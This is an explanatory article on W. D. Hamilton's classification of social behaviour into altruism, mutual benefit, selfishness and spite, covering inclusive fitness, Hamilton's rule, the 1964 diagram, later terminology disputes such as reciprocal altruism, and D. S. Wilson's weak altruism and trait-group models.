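# Hamilton's fourfold classification of social behaviour: altruism, mutual benefit, selfishness and spite

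## The four kinds of social behaviour and where the scheme came from

In evolutionary biology, a behaviour is social when it changes the reproductive success of both the animal that performs it and at least one other individual. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted such behaviours by whether the performer and the other individual each leave more or fewer offspring as a result. Biologists call the four combinations mutual benefit (both gain), altruism (the performer loses and the other gains), selfishness (the performer gains and the other loses) and spite (both lose).

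The grid goes back to a diagram near the end of Hamilton's *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964). Hamilton drew it while working on the narrower question of why some animals appear to sacrifice themselves for others. Natural selection spreads traits whose bearers leave more offspring, so a tendency to leave fewer offspring for the benefit of others ought to die out. To answer the question, he needed a way to add up gains and losses that fall on different individuals, and the four kinds of behaviour follow from that calculation.

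### Actors, recipients and relatedness

Suppose a bird skips a nesting attempt in which she would have raised one chick, and instead feeds the young of her full sister, who raises three more chicks than she could have alone. The helper is the *actor*, the individual whose behaviour we are considering. Her sister is the *recipient*, an individual whose fitness the behaviour changes. *Fitness* means reproductive success, usually measured as the number of surviving offspring over a lifetime. The *direct fitness effect* of a behaviour is the change it makes to the actor's own number of offspring, here a loss of one. The effect depends on what the actor would otherwise have done, so it would have been zero if the helper had had no chance of nesting that year.

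The sister's extra chicks matter for the helper's genes too, because sisters share genes through their parents. *Relatedness*, written r, measures how genetically similar the recipient is to the actor, with the population average as the zero point. Without inbreeding, r is 1/2 between full siblings, 1/4 between half-siblings, 1/8 between first cousins and 0 between individuals with no family connection. The zero point explains an apparent paradox that Gardner (2015) points out in *Hamilton's Rule*: people are related to their siblings by only one half although they share 99% of their genes with chimpanzees. It also means that r is negative when the recipient is less likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes.

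The *indirect fitness effect* is the change that a behaviour makes to the offspring of others, multiplied by relatedness. For the helper it is half of three, or 1.5. Her *inclusive fitness* effect is the sum of the direct and the indirect effect, minus 1 plus 1.5, which leaves a gain of 0.5. *Hamilton's rule* puts the same sum as a condition. Selection favours a behaviour when

rb − c > 0,

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the actor. Here b is 3 and c is 1, so the helping passes. If the sister had raised only two extra chicks, the helper's genes would have broken even, and with one extra chick selection would have worked against helping.

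To define inclusive fitness, Hamilton took the individual's own production of adult offspring and removed whatever was due to the help or harm of neighbours. He then added the individual's own effects on its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. In the example, the three extra chicks count at half their value toward the helper's inclusive fitness. They don't count toward the sister's, since she would not have raised them alone, or toward that of a cousin who did nothing. Inclusive fitness is therefore not an animal's own offspring plus a share of all its relatives' offspring, though it is easily misread that way.

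### One clear case for each kind

By convention biologists write the effect on the actor first and the effect on the recipient second, so that −/+ stands for altruism.

| | Recipient gains (+) | Recipient loses (−) |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains (+)** | **Mutual benefit:** an animal helps to rear another's young, and the larger group that results improves its own survival | **Selfishness:** a herring gull eats a neighbour's unattended chicks |
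| **Actor loses (−)** | **Altruism:** a worker bee dies defending the hive | **Spite:** a fire-ant worker kills a queen that lacks a gene the worker carries |

The group-living example comes from *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007). In many cooperatively breeding species, everyone in a larger group may survive better or find more food, so an individual can gain by rearing young that are not its own. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, mentions that herring gulls sometimes take to eating unguarded eggs and live chicks in their own colony, which gives the gull a meal but deprives the parents of their young.

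Dugatkin (2007), in *Inclusive Fitness Theory from Darwin to Hamilton*, calls the worker bees that sacrifice themselves for the hive the ultimate animal example of altruism. Workers of most bees, ants and wasps cannot mate, but they have functioning ovaries, and their unfertilised eggs develop into males (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks 2001, *Spite*). A worker bee that dies for the hive therefore gives up a small chance of having sons, while the rest of the colony benefits.

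Spite is much harder to illustrate. In the red fire ant, workers that carry the b variant of the gene *Gp-9* kill queens that have no copy of it. This ends the queen's reproduction but doesn't reduce the worker's, because the worker is sterile. Foster and colleagues therefore include acts that don't reduce the actor's reproduction in their spite category. Under the strict definition, which requires both parties to lose, even this example doesn't quite qualify.

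The signs in the grid refer only to direct effects, while Hamilton's rule also includes indirect ones. An act can therefore be altruistic and still satisfy the rule, as does all altruism that selection has favoured. A worker bee's defence of the hive counts as altruism because it lowers the bee's own expected number of offspring. The tendency exists because the act raises the bee's inclusive fitness, but it is still classed as altruism.

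### Effects, not motives

A behaviour's place in the grid does not depend on what the animal feels, perceives or intends. Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation, neither of which can replace the other. A *proximate* explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour, and an *ultimate* explanation describes the fitness consequences through which selection has kept it. West and colleagues illustrate the difference with the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls, which remove eggshells from their nests. The proximate explanation is that a gull is more likely to carry off an object that is white or egg-coloured, has a frilly edge and weighs about as much as a feather. The ultimate explanation is that removing shells makes herring gulls and other aerial predators less likely to find the brood.

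Brain-imaging experiments on people have found that punishing someone who fails to cooperate activates the dorsal striatum, a region associated with reward. The proximate reason people punish is therefore that it gives them satisfaction, but the classification of punishment depends on its effects on numbers of offspring. According to West and colleagues, punishment may be selfish if it makes the punisher's group cooperate more and the punisher gains from that, altruistic if it makes the punished individual more helpful to the punisher's relatives, and spiteful if it harms competitors of those relatives.

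Hamilton concluded from his model that, in each kind of situation, "the individual will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to relatedness. He was careful to write "seem", since an ant can behave this way without understanding what a cousin is.

### The problem of altruism before 1964

When Hamilton began his work, the usual explanation of self-sacrifice was that stable, cooperative groups outlast others, so their members' habits spread. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior* (1963), Hamilton doubted this explanation because selection between whole groups is slow, while selection among the individuals within each group is constant, and because hardly anyone had supported it with mathematics. The one model he discussed was by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1932 had imagined a population of small tribes, each growing faster the more altruists it contained.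 Haldane showed that a gene for altruism could at first increase in number. Hamilton replied that the gene's share of each tribe falls from the start, and that the gene must eventually disappear unless the tribes mix and re-form from time to time so that altruists, by chance or otherwise, become concentrated again in some of them.

Hamilton's own approach was to follow a gene, G, that inclines its carriers to help others even though they have fewer offspring as a result. When a carrier loses offspring, copies of G disappear from the next generation. When a random stranger gains offspring, they carry G at the same frequency as the rest of the population, so its share doesn't change. When a brother gains offspring, on average half of the genes he passes on are copies of the helper's, inherited from the same parents, and the other half are like a stranger's. G therefore spreads if it is more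 common among the genes the behaviour adds than in the population as a whole. Hamilton wrote k for the relative's gain divided by the altruist's loss and r for their relatedness, and gave the condition as k > 1/r. The gain must be more than twice the loss for full siblings and more than four times the loss for half-siblings.

Hamilton acknowledged that parts of this were not new. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had asked how a foul-tasting caterpillar could evolve bright colours that get it killed. He answered that a predator that has tasted one caterpillar avoids its siblings. Protecting a sibling has only half the selective force of protecting the caterpillar itself, but the whole brood benefits. In 1955 Haldane discussed whether a gene that leads a person to risk death for a drowning child could spread. Two years later Williams and Williams analysed altruism among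 siblings in social insects. Frank (2013) grants that such analyses hinted at a general concept but finds that none of them expressed it clearly and convincingly. Hamilton added a single rule for every degree of kinship and a quantity that selection tends to increase.

Gardner recounts that Hamilton, then a doctoral student, wrote the long 1964 article before the short note published in 1963. A reviewer, later revealed to be the biologist John Maynard Smith, asked him to split the article in two, and while the manuscript was pending Hamilton condensed its main result into the note. *Nature* rejected the note at once and suggested a psychological or sociological journal. *The American Naturalist* printed it as a letter to the editor, just over two pages long. The note contains the rule but not the fourfold classification, which first appeared in the long article. Gardner traces the name "Hamilton's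 rule" to a 1977 paper by E. L. Charnov.

### Inside the 1964 diagram

The model behind the diagram describes organisms that breed once and then die. Hamilton gave each individual one basic unit of reproduction and treated everything else as an addition or a subtraction. An individual's fitness is then

1 + δa + e°,

where δa is the effect of its own genes on its own reproduction and e° is the sum of what its neighbours do to it. Working with e° directly is awkward, since it depends on which genes the neighbours happen to carry. Hamilton therefore reversed the bookkeeping and charged every effect to the individual that causes it.

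An effect on a relative of degree r then has two parts. A fraction r falls on genes that the relative and the actor both inherited from a common ancestor, and the remaining 1 − r falls on other genes. The sum of the r-portions over everyone affected, including the actor, is the inclusive fitness effect, which Hamilton wrote δR•. The sum of the remainders is what he called the diluting effect. It changes the size of the population's stock of genes but not its composition, so it can alter the speed of selection but not its direction. In this model, a gene that gives its carriers' siblings some advantage spreads exactly half as fast as a gene that gives the carriers themselves the same advantage.

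With this in hand Hamilton needed two quantities to classify a behaviour. One is δa, the effect on self. The other is δT°, the total effect on all neighbours. He defined k as their ratio:

δT° = k δa.

k is positive if self and neighbours both gain or both lose, and negative if one side gains and the other loses. His diagram set out the possibilities as follows, with his words in quotation marks.

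| | Neighbours gain (δT° positive) | Neighbours lose (δT° negative) |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual gains (δa positive)** | k positive: "Selected" | k negative: "Selfish behaviour ?" |
| **Individual loses (δa negative)** | k negative: "Altruistic behaviour ?" | k positive: "Counter-selected" |

Hamilton's 1964 diagram was a table of predictions about what selection would do. Two of its cells name a kind of behaviour, each with a question mark because the signs alone could not determine the outcome. The other two give the predicted outcome. The columns also differ slightly from those of the modern grid, which refer to a recipient. Hamilton's δT° is a sum over everybody affected, so an act that feeds two neighbours and robs a third is placed according to the net total.

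To remove the question marks Hamilton worked out the sign of the inclusive fitness effect. The effect on neighbours counts at their average relatedness, r°, and the effect on self counts in full:

δR• = r°δT° + δa.

Substituting kδa for δT° gives

δR• = δa(kr° + 1).

An altruist loses, so δa is negative, and the product can be positive only if the bracket is negative as well. That requires kr° to be less than −1, or

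−k > 1/r°.

This is the 1963 condition again, with a minus sign because k is signed in the 1964 article, whereas in the earlier note it was a plain ratio of gain to loss. It is also equivalent to the modern rule. If the cost c is the actor's loss, −δa, and the benefit b is the neighbours' gain, δT°, then −k = b/c and the condition becomes b/c > 1/r. Multiplying both sides by r and c, which are both positive, gives rb > c, or rb − c > 0.

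An animal that follows the rule would give up its life to save more than two brothers, more than four half-brothers or more than eight first cousins. Saving exactly two brothers only breaks even, because two lives at half value equal the one life lost. The condition is reversed for selfish behaviour, where the actor gains. Since δa is now positive, the bracket must be positive too, so −k must be smaller than 1/r. Siblings should take food or space from each other whenever the taker can use at least half of what the other loses. An animal should take four units from a half-sibling if it can use one of them. With very distant relatives, the rule allows almost any amount of waste. Hamilton remarked that, from a gene's point of view, it is worthwhile to deprive a large number of them for a small reproductive advantage.

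Hamilton illustrated altruism with a bird's alarm call. Calling makes the bird slightly more conspicuous to an approaching predator, but it greatly reduces the danger to a nearby bird that has not noticed the predator. So k is negative and presumably well below −1. For selection to favour the call, it must spare a brother more than twice the risk it brings on the caller, or a first cousin more than eight times that risk. Hamilton did not multiply the benefit by the size of the flock. He reasoned that a predator would hardly surprise more than one bird, so warning hundreds saves little more than warning one.

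He had no measurements of either risk, and the example illustrates the condition but does not test it. He had already written in the 1963 note that calls that help neighbours, related or not, should arise only when the caller's risk is very slight and the average neighbour is not too distant a relative. He had some support on kinship from bird-ringing studies, which indicated that adults on neighbouring territories were often more closely related than their powers of flight would suggest.

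### When fitness only changes hands

Hamilton thought negative values of k more likely than positive ones. Survival and reproduction depend on material things, and what one animal eats another cannot. Fitness then behaves somewhat like a substance that passes from hand to hand. The pure case is k = −1, in which the neighbours gain exactly what the actor loses, or lose exactly what it gains, and the gene pool keeps the same size from one generation to the next. Putting −1 for k in the formula gives

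δR• = δa(1 − r°).

For any relative who is not a genetic copy, 1 − r° is positive, so the inclusive fitness effect of a one-for-one transfer has the same sign as the effect on self. Selection therefore never favours giving up a unit of fitness so that a brother gains one, and it always favours taking a unit from him. Kinship only slows the spread of genes for taking. A gene for taking from full siblings spreads half as fast as one that brings the same gain without reducing a relative's fitness.

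Clones, including identical twins, are the exception. Their r is 1, so the bracket is zero and a one-for-one transfer in either direction is neutral. Twins carry the same genes, so if one has one fewer offspring and the other one more, the number of copies is unchanged. If the receiving twin gains even slightly more than the giver loses, selection favours giving. Hamilton added that even clones are not strictly certain to share a gene, because one copy may have mutated.

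Hamilton's results are weaker for the column of the diagram in which behaviour harms neighbours. For behaviour that benefits neighbours, he proved that selection always raises average inclusive fitness. For harmful behaviour, he showed only that each generation's change starts towards higher average inclusive fitness, and it might overshoot. He wrote that he had designed the model to illuminate altruism, and that it covered selfish and competitive behaviour less fully, especially where the effects are large.

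### Names for the remaining cells

Hamilton settled the other two cells easily in 1964. When k is positive and r lies between 0 and 1, the bracket kr + 1 is always positive, so the effect on self decides the outcome. An act that helps everyone spreads and an act that hurts everyone disappears, hence the labels "Selected" and "Counter-selected". According to Foster and colleagues, Hamilton revised the second conclusion in 1970, after discussions with the theorist George Price. He named the mutually harmful cell spite and argued that selection could favour it if the victim's relatedness to the actor was negative. In the formula, a value of r far enough below zero makes the bracket negative, and multiplying a loss to self by a negative bracket gives a gain.

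Hamilton supplied the terms selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970, as West and colleagues report. Gardner lists selfishness among the terms that came later, along with mutual benefit and spite, but the words "Selfish behaviour" appear in Hamilton's 1964 diagram.

Hamilton left the cell in which both parties gain without a settled name. Biologists called it cooperation or mutualism, but both words had other uses in the field. In 2007 West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" instead, noting that Maynard Smith had apparently used the phrase in the same sense in 1982. Their version of the table classifies behaviours that natural selection has favoured, so all four cells hold behaviours that can evolve, and it omits the 1964 verdicts on which behaviours selection would favour. Foster's encyclopedia entry *Altruism* (2008) still labels the +/+ cell "Mutualism".

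## Counting lifetime effects on the actor's own offspring

Whether a behaviour gets a plus or a minus depends on how long an observer counts its effects and on whose offspring serve as the comparison. West and colleagues specified both in their 2007 review because biologists, particularly those working on humans and microbes, were using the same words for different things. They count effects over the actor's whole lifetime and in absolute terms, as a rise or fall in the number of the actor's own offspring that survive to adulthood.

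### Why the lifetime total matters

In the earlier example, a bird gives up one chick of her own to help her sister raise three more. Suppose that helpers often take over the territory when the resident breeder dies, so that helping brings her an average of 1.5 extra offspring in later years. Her direct effect is −1 over one season, which makes the help look altruistic, but +0.5 over her lifetime, which makes it mutually beneficial.

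The lifetime figure is preferable because of Hamilton's rule, rb − c > 0. If the actor's direct effect, −c, is positive, helping satisfies the rule even when r is zero, so the direct benefit is enough to explain the behaviour without appealing to kinship. If −c is negative, only a positive value of rb can make up the loss, so the help must be reaching individuals that carry the same gene. The sign of −c therefore determines which kind of explanation applies and what kind of evidence it needs.

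A direct benefit can come from a shared interest, as when everyone survives better in a larger group. It can also come from enforcement, when others reward cooperators or punish *cheaters*, who do less than their fair share but still benefit from what others do. An indirect benefit requires some way of directing help towards carriers of the gene. Animals may recognise their relatives and favour them. They may also settle so close to their birthplace that most neighbours are relatives, so even indiscriminate help reaches kin. More rarely, a *greenbeard* gene may give its carriers both a visible marker and a tendency to help others that have it.

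Counting only one season's offspring would class both the bird that later inherits a territory and the worker bee that dies for the hive as altruists, although only the bee's behaviour needs kinship to explain it. Over her lifetime, the bird gains 0.5 directly and another 1.5 through her sister's chicks, so selection favours her help more strongly than it would favour the same help to a stranger. Classing her help as mutual benefit therefore means that the direct benefit would have been sufficient, though kinship may still have contributed.

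Effects on the actor's number of offspring are counted in absolute terms because a gene becomes more common when its carriers outreproduce the breeding population as a whole, not just the few individuals they live with. Comparing the actor only with its groupmates, as the biologist D. S. Wilson did in defining weak altruism, leaves out any benefit that the whole group shares. A behaviour that raises the actor's own number of offspring can therefore look like a sacrifice.

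Even when offspring are counted over a lifetime, the classification of some cases depends on definitions. Foster mentions human menopause, which appears to reduce a woman's own reproduction while she helps to raise her grandchildren, and says it would be altruism under some definitions. If only her own children count towards her direct fitness, the effect on her is negative, and the extra grandchildren are a benefit to her sons and daughters. An observer who counted all her descendants could find a positive effect on her instead.

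### Lehmann and Keller's "cooperation"

Other biologists had already counted effects in the same way, using different terms. In *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, Lehmann and Keller (2006) wanted to organise the hundreds of models proposed to explain why animals help one another. They called any such behaviour within a species *helping*, and divided it into cooperation, which raises the actor's direct fitness, and altruism, which lowers it.

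In their basic model individuals interact in pairs. A helper pays C offspring and creates a benefit of B. A fraction f of the benefit comes straight back to the helper, as it does when an animal defends a nest that it shares, and the rest goes to the partner. After each round the two meet again with probability w. The partner remembers the help with probability m, and returns β units for each unit that it remembers. The helper's direct effect then has the same sign as

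fB + (1 − f)wmβB − C.

The first term is the part of the benefit that the helper keeps, the second is what it gets back through the partner's response, and the third is the cost of helping. Suppose B is 4, C is 1 and f is 0, meaning that none of the benefit comes straight back to the helper. With m at 0.8, β at 0.5 and a 0.9 chance of meeting again, the sum is 1.44 − 1, or +0.44, and the help is cooperation. If the chance of meeting again falls to 0.5, the sum becomes 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. The help is then altruism, and it can spread only if relatives receive enough of the help.

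The sign of the direct effect can also depend on how many others help. In *Synergy, partner choice and frequency dependence*, a reply to their critics, Lehmann and Keller considered help that brings a benefit only when both partners give it. If each then gains D, and a fraction p of the population helps, a helper's direct effect is Dp − C. With D at 4 and C at 1, this is positive when more than a quarter of the population helps. Below that level, helping can spread only if helpers tend to meet relatives.

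Lehmann and Keller justified the dividing line as West and colleagues would a year later, arguing that help which benefits the actor evolves under different conditions from help which harms it. They complained that an earlier classification by Sachs and colleagues had left this distinction unclear for reciprocal help. The journal printed 15 commentaries, and by Lehmann and Keller's own count 14 generally endorsed the framework.

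Grafen supported this approach in *Various remarks on Lehmann and Keller's article*, agreeing that much of the literature had failed to grasp the power of Hamilton's classification. He stressed that Hamilton's rule need not hold for two arbitrary numbers in a model labelled b and c, just as Newton's second law need not hold for arbitrary quantities labelled F, m and a. The costs and benefits have to be the net effects on fitness. He therefore saw no need for the fraction f, since an actor that gains has a negative net cost. Lehmann and Keller kept f to show that helping can benefit the actor even if the partner never responds.

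Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli dissented, denying that the distinction between helping with a net direct benefit and helping without one was fundamental. Lehmann and Keller replied that their own definition of altruism was exactly Hamilton's. Fletcher and Doebeli later described the competing claims, in *A simple explanation for altruism* (2009), as different "fitness accounting techniques" applied to similar situations. If that is right, the two sides can agree about which behaviours spread and still disagree about which to call altruistic.

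### Why the +/+ cell got a new name

Lehmann and Keller called the +/+ cell "cooperation". West and colleagues objected because the name implies that a direct benefit always explains cooperation, whereas many biologists used the word for any help, including help that reduces the actor's direct fitness. Zoologists speak of "cooperative breeding" whenever animals help to rear young that are not their own, and a major question in that field is how far the helpers gain directly and how far through relatives. If "cooperation" or "helping" meant +/+ by definition, the term would presuppose an answer to that question.

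They objected to "mutualism" because ecologists use it for cooperation between species, such as flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them. The two ideas also differ in that a +/+ behaviour is one act with two effects, while a mutualism between species consists of what each party does to the other. It is much harder to explain why two species should go on serving each other than why selection would favour an act that benefits its performer, and using the same word for both can make the harder problem look solved.

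West and colleagues conceded that new terms usually add to confusion, but they thought one worthwhile here. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had already used their chosen term, "mutual benefit", in 1995 for cases where partners achieve more together than apart, in contrast to cases where some individuals force others to cooperate. It was unclear how this distinction applied to punishment, which forces cooperation but may benefit both sides in the long run. In the 2007 sense, only the signs of the fitness effects on actor and recipient matter, so enforced help can also be mutually beneficial. The older name, mutualism, remained in use. Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, defines it as cooperation that on average raises the direct fitness of both actor and recipient.

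### When a benefit to others counts as cooperation

West and colleagues kept "cooperation" as a broader word for helping, whether it benefits or harms the actor. They count a behaviour as cooperation only if selection favours it at least partly because it benefits the recipient.

An elephant benefits from producing dung because it gets rid of waste, and a dung beetle benefits from using the dung, so the behaviour is +/+. But elephants would produce dung even if there were no beetles. The beetle's gain is a by-product, so it seems unhelpful to say that the elephant is cooperating.

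The same holds for two species of bacteria, A and B, that each feed on the other's waste. Each benefits the other by getting rid of what it doesn't need, which is mutual benefit without cooperation. If A then evolves to release more waste because well-fed B cells release more of the waste that A eats, the extra release counts as cooperation, since it evolved because of its benefit to B. Biologists have called this by-product reciprocity or invested benefits. It also fits what Carter calls pseudoreciprocity, an unconditional investment in a partner that brings back an inevitable by-product. Neither species needs to detect or punish cheaters, because B cannot eat without producing waste.

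Under this definition all altruism is cooperation, since an act that lowers the actor's reproduction can persist only through its benefit to others. Only some mutually beneficial acts qualify. West and colleagues compare their test with the distinction between a signal and a cue in research on animal communication. A signal evolved because it changes the behaviour of those that receive it, whereas a cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use as a guide. The rustling of a mouse is a cue to an owl, because mice did not evolve to rustle in order to guide owls. The test covers the selection that maintains a behaviour now as well as the selection that first produced it, so a trait that began as a by-product can become cooperation later.

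The condition makes cooperation harder to identify than mutual benefit. In the bacterial example, an observer would see the same exchange of waste before and after A's change. Telling the cases apart would require finding out whether A releases more waste than it would if B gave nothing in return. West and colleagues admit that such questions may be hard to answer for some +/+ behaviours, but they regard these questions as the important ones.

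Foster raises a related difficulty about force. If an individual helps only because another forces it to, the adaptation belongs to the enforcer, and Foster would probably not count the help as an altruistic adaptation. He makes an exception when force and kinship act together. In many insect colonies, queens and workers suppress egg-laying by other workers. A worker that cannot reproduce successfully as a result does better by raising relatives, so selection favours her restraint as well as their policing.

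The definition did not become standard. Kokko (2007) welcomed the review's work on terminology but found it telling that its definition of "cooperation" still differed from the one Bergmüller and colleagues used. Bshary and Bergmüller adopted the word "helping" for any behaviour that increases another individual's direct fitness. *The Limits of Our Explanation* (Khan 2024), a philosophical study of cooperation in bacteria, follows Sachs and colleagues in defining cooperation as any social behaviour that benefits the recipient, so the elephant does cooperate with the beetle under this definition.

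### Reciprocal altruism

The best-known term that conflicts with lifetime counting is "reciprocal altruism", from the biologist Robert Trivers. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), he showed how selection could favour help between individuals that are not close kin if those who receive help later return it, and how selection could work against cheaters who don't. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses, in which one animal removes parasites from another, to warning cries in birds, and to human exchange.

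Trivers defined altruistic behaviour as behaviour that benefits an organism that is not a close relative while being "apparently detrimental to the organism performing the behavior". He measured benefit and detriment as contributions to inclusive fitness. West and colleagues point out that behaviour fitting this definition literally could not evolve, because it would lower the actor's inclusive fitness. The definition works only if the loss is short-term and a larger benefit follows. An animal that gives up one unit of fitness today and receives three next month as a result has gained two. The return counts as an effect of helping because it would not have come otherwise. Over the actor's lifetime, reciprocal altruism is therefore +/+.

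In his 1985 book *Social Evolution*, Trivers partly came round to Hamilton's categories. He defined cooperation as +/+ and wrote that with a return benefit "the altruism becomes a form of cooperation". Elsewhere he described two individuals who "trade altruistic acts", and he named kinship and reciprocity as two ways of explaining altruism. Here he was classifying each act by its effect at the time, when the helper has lost something and depends on someone else to repay it. He also made the practical argument, which West and colleagues accept in part, that future effects are uncertain and observers often cannot see them.

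Both sides describe the same sequence, a loss followed by a gain, but disagree about when to stop counting. Carter likewise thinks the wider controversy about reciprocity depends more on the meaning of words than on observable behaviour or evolutionary theory. But West and colleagues suspect that the term "reciprocal altruism" helped to spread the mistaken idea that kin selection and reciprocity are the two leading explanations of altruism. In their scheme, reciprocity is one of several ways in which helping can benefit the helper, and it explains no altruism unless the partners are also related. Hamilton thought the term a misnomer and used "reciprocal cooperation" in a 1981 article with Robert Axelrod. West and colleagues prefer that phrase, or simply "reciprocity", but expect "reciprocal altruism" to persist because it has been used for so long.

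Research on human cooperation raises the same problem. In 2003, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher described *strong reciprocity*, a tendency to reward people who follow social norms and punish those who break them. In laboratory games people do this at their own expense, even with strangers they will never meet again, and the experimenters called such behaviour altruistic. West and colleagues answer that this tendency may have evolved because it generally benefited its bearers directly. It would then misfire in a one-off game, since evolved mechanisms do not work perfectly in every situation. On this view, a plus or minus describes the average effect of a disposition, and a single act can have a different sign.

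Their review sets out the resulting signs as follows.

| Term | Effect on actor | Effect on recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | − | + |
| Reciprocal altruism | + | + |
| Weak altruism | − or + | + |
| Strong reciprocity | − or + | − or + |
| Cooperation | − or + | + |
| Mutual benefit | + | + |

Strong reciprocity has both signs in the last column because it includes rewards and punishments. Only altruism and mutual benefit have a pair of signs fixed by definition. The signs for reciprocal altruism follow from the argument about lifetime returns.

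### Behaviour that costs the actor nothing

The 2007 definitions do not classify behaviour that is neither costly nor beneficial to the actor. Lehmann and Keller likewise omit this case, defining cooperation by a direct effect above zero and altruism by one below zero. Foster, by contrast, labels the lower row of his 2008 grid "– or 0", so help that leaves the actor's lifetime reproduction unchanged is altruism, and harm that leaves it unchanged is spite. On this reading, the sterile fire-ant worker that kills a queen fits the spite cell.

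Foster's placement fits the purpose of the scheme. When c is zero, a direct benefit can't explain the behaviour, and Hamilton's rule reduces to rb > 0, so relatedness has to explain it. But the placement groups free help, which evolves with any positive relatedness, with costly help, which evolves only if the benefit exceeds c/r.

An effect of zero may also reflect the choice of baseline, meaning what the actor would otherwise have done. A fully sterile worker loses no offspring by feeding a larva, because she would not have had any. But she has lost many potential offspring by developing as a worker rather than a queen.

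A social behaviour must change someone else's fitness, so an act with no effect on the recipient's fitness falls outside the grid. When a beetle carries off dung that an elephant has no further use for, the beetle gains and the elephant is unaffected, so the beetle's act is not social. The elephant's act of leaving the dung is social because it benefits the beetle.

### Single acts and whole interactions

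Hamilton's categories apply to single acts, but Khan uses "mutual benefit" mainly for interactions or outcomes in which both parties gain. She argues that an act that plainly benefits its performer needs no special explanation. For her, the puzzle is why partners in a beneficial joint activity don't cheat, since each could contribute less and still share in the benefits. Her main example is the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells work in groups to prey on other microbes.

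The two usages can classify the same event differently. Suppose that two cells can each give up 3 units of fitness to secrete digestive enzymes, and that each cell's enzymes release food worth 4 units, which the pair share equally. If both secrete, each gains 4 − 3 = 1 compared with neither secreting, so the interaction is mutually beneficial. But if the other cell's behaviour is held fixed, a cell that secretes loses 3 and gets back 2, a net loss of 1, while its neighbour gains 2. Secreting is then altruistic, and by Hamilton's rule it spreads only if r is more than 1/2. A cheater that secretes nothing while its partner secretes gains 2 instead of 1.

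If each cell's enzymes released food worth 8 units, the secreting cell would get back 4 for the 3 it spent, and both the act and the interaction would be +/+. The two classifications differ only when an actor's share of what it produces is smaller than what it spends. A biologist who reports "mutual benefit" in a joint activity therefore needs to say whether the comparison is with one individual holding back or with nobody taking part.

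### When classifying is not worth the trouble

West and colleagues end by cautioning that defining a behaviour under their own scheme may be extremely hard and "might not be the most useful way forward". Many bacteria, for example, release siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron from the surroundings. Both the producer and neighbouring cells can use the iron. Whether this is altruism or mutual benefit depends on how much of the gain returns to the producer and how much goes to its relatives. In such cases, West and colleagues suggest describing who bears the costs and who receives the benefits, without deciding whether the net effect is positive or negative.

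Delayed benefits can also make a behaviour hard to classify. If helping improves an animal's chance of becoming the dominant breeder in its group, it is mutually beneficial, but this may not be obvious at the time. West and colleagues accept that researchers may do better to describe the immediate effects in such a case, but they object to calling the behaviour altruism based on those effects alone.

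Useful predictions often don't require classifying the behaviour. Griffin and West predicted in 2003 that helpers in cooperatively breeding vertebrates should favour relatives more strongly in species where their help makes more of a difference. The prediction holds whether or not the helpers also gain directly. Stuart West and Angus Buckling predicted how investment in shared products such as siderophores should vary with the environment and population structure, and experimenters could test this without settling whether producing them was altruistic.

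The classification can also cover behaviour not ordinarily called help, such as dispersal. If an animal leaves its birthplace at a cost to itself and this reduces the competition its relatives face there, its departure is altruistic. If it also reaches a better habitat or avoids inbreeding, the departure may be mutually beneficial. West and colleagues think it is often unnecessary to classify dispersal this way, but they regard the discovery that one theory covers dispersal, sex ratios and helping as a huge breakthrough.

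## Measuring cost against the actor's own group: weak and strong altruism

Suppose a bacterium releases siderophores, and its own share of the iron they bring in raises its fitness more than making them lowers it. The producer then leaves more descendants than if it had made none. Neighbours that make none do better still, because they get the same iron without making the molecules. This is mutual benefit when measured by lifetime number of offspring. The American biologist David Sloan Wilson counts it as altruism, because selection within that cluster of cells works against the producer. He calls it *weak altruism*, and keeps *strong altruism* for acts that also lower the actor's fitness in absolute terms.

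### Groups that form, mix and form again

Group selection had a poor reputation when Wilson took it up. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards had proposed that animals limit their breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food, while groups of unrestrained breeders die out. Theorists found that this process could work only under very restrictive conditions, such as small groups that exchange hardly any members.

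Wilson (1975), in *A theory of group selection*, described a different kind of group. Most organisms spend nearly all their lives in a small area and travel widely only in one brief stage. A caterpillar lives on one or a few plants, but as a butterfly it crosses whole fields. Individuals therefore feed and compete in groups much smaller than the interbreeding population. Wilson called these *trait-groups*. Their members later disperse and breed, and the offspring settle into new groups. Hamilton had pointed out in 1963 that Haldane's tribes would have needed the same regular mixing.

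Wilson's model has two types, A and B, which differ only in a trait that A has. The trait changes its bearer's own fitness by s and the fitness of each other group member by o. A B-individual receives o from every A in its group, while an A receives o from every other A, plus s from its own trait. Inside a group, A therefore outreproduces B only if s > o. But a group of n members gains from the trait whenever s + (n − 1)o > 0, so a warning call can benefit a flock and still leave the callers worse off than the silent birds.

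Suppose there are two flocks of 100 birds, one with 75 callers and the other with 25. In the first flock, where warnings are frequent, 72% of callers and 80% of silent birds survive. In the second, 32% of callers and 40% of silent birds survive. The first flock keeps 54 callers and 20 silent birds, and the second keeps 8 callers and 30 silent birds. Callers fall from 75% to 73% of the first flock and from 25% to 21% of the second, but they rise from 50% to 55% of all the birds, since 62 of the 112 survivors are callers. If the flocks stayed apart, callers would eventually vanish from each. Because the survivors leave, breed and form new flocks, the next flocks start with more callers on average.

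To find the condition for the whole population, Wilson averaged each type's success over all the groups. Slightly rearranged, his result is that A spreads if

s > o(1 − V),

where V is n times the difference between the share of As in the average A's group and their share in the average B's group. If every group has the same composition, V is 0 and the condition is s > o, as in a single group. If As and Bs live entirely apart, V equals n, and A spreads whenever it benefits the group.

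When groups form at random, V is 1. An A then has the same companions on average as a B, but its group also includes the A itself. The condition becomes s > 0, so any trait that raises its bearer's fitness in absolute terms spreads, even if the other members gain far more. A trait that lowers its bearer's fitness by 1 and each companion's by 3 becomes more common within every mixed group but still dies out overall.

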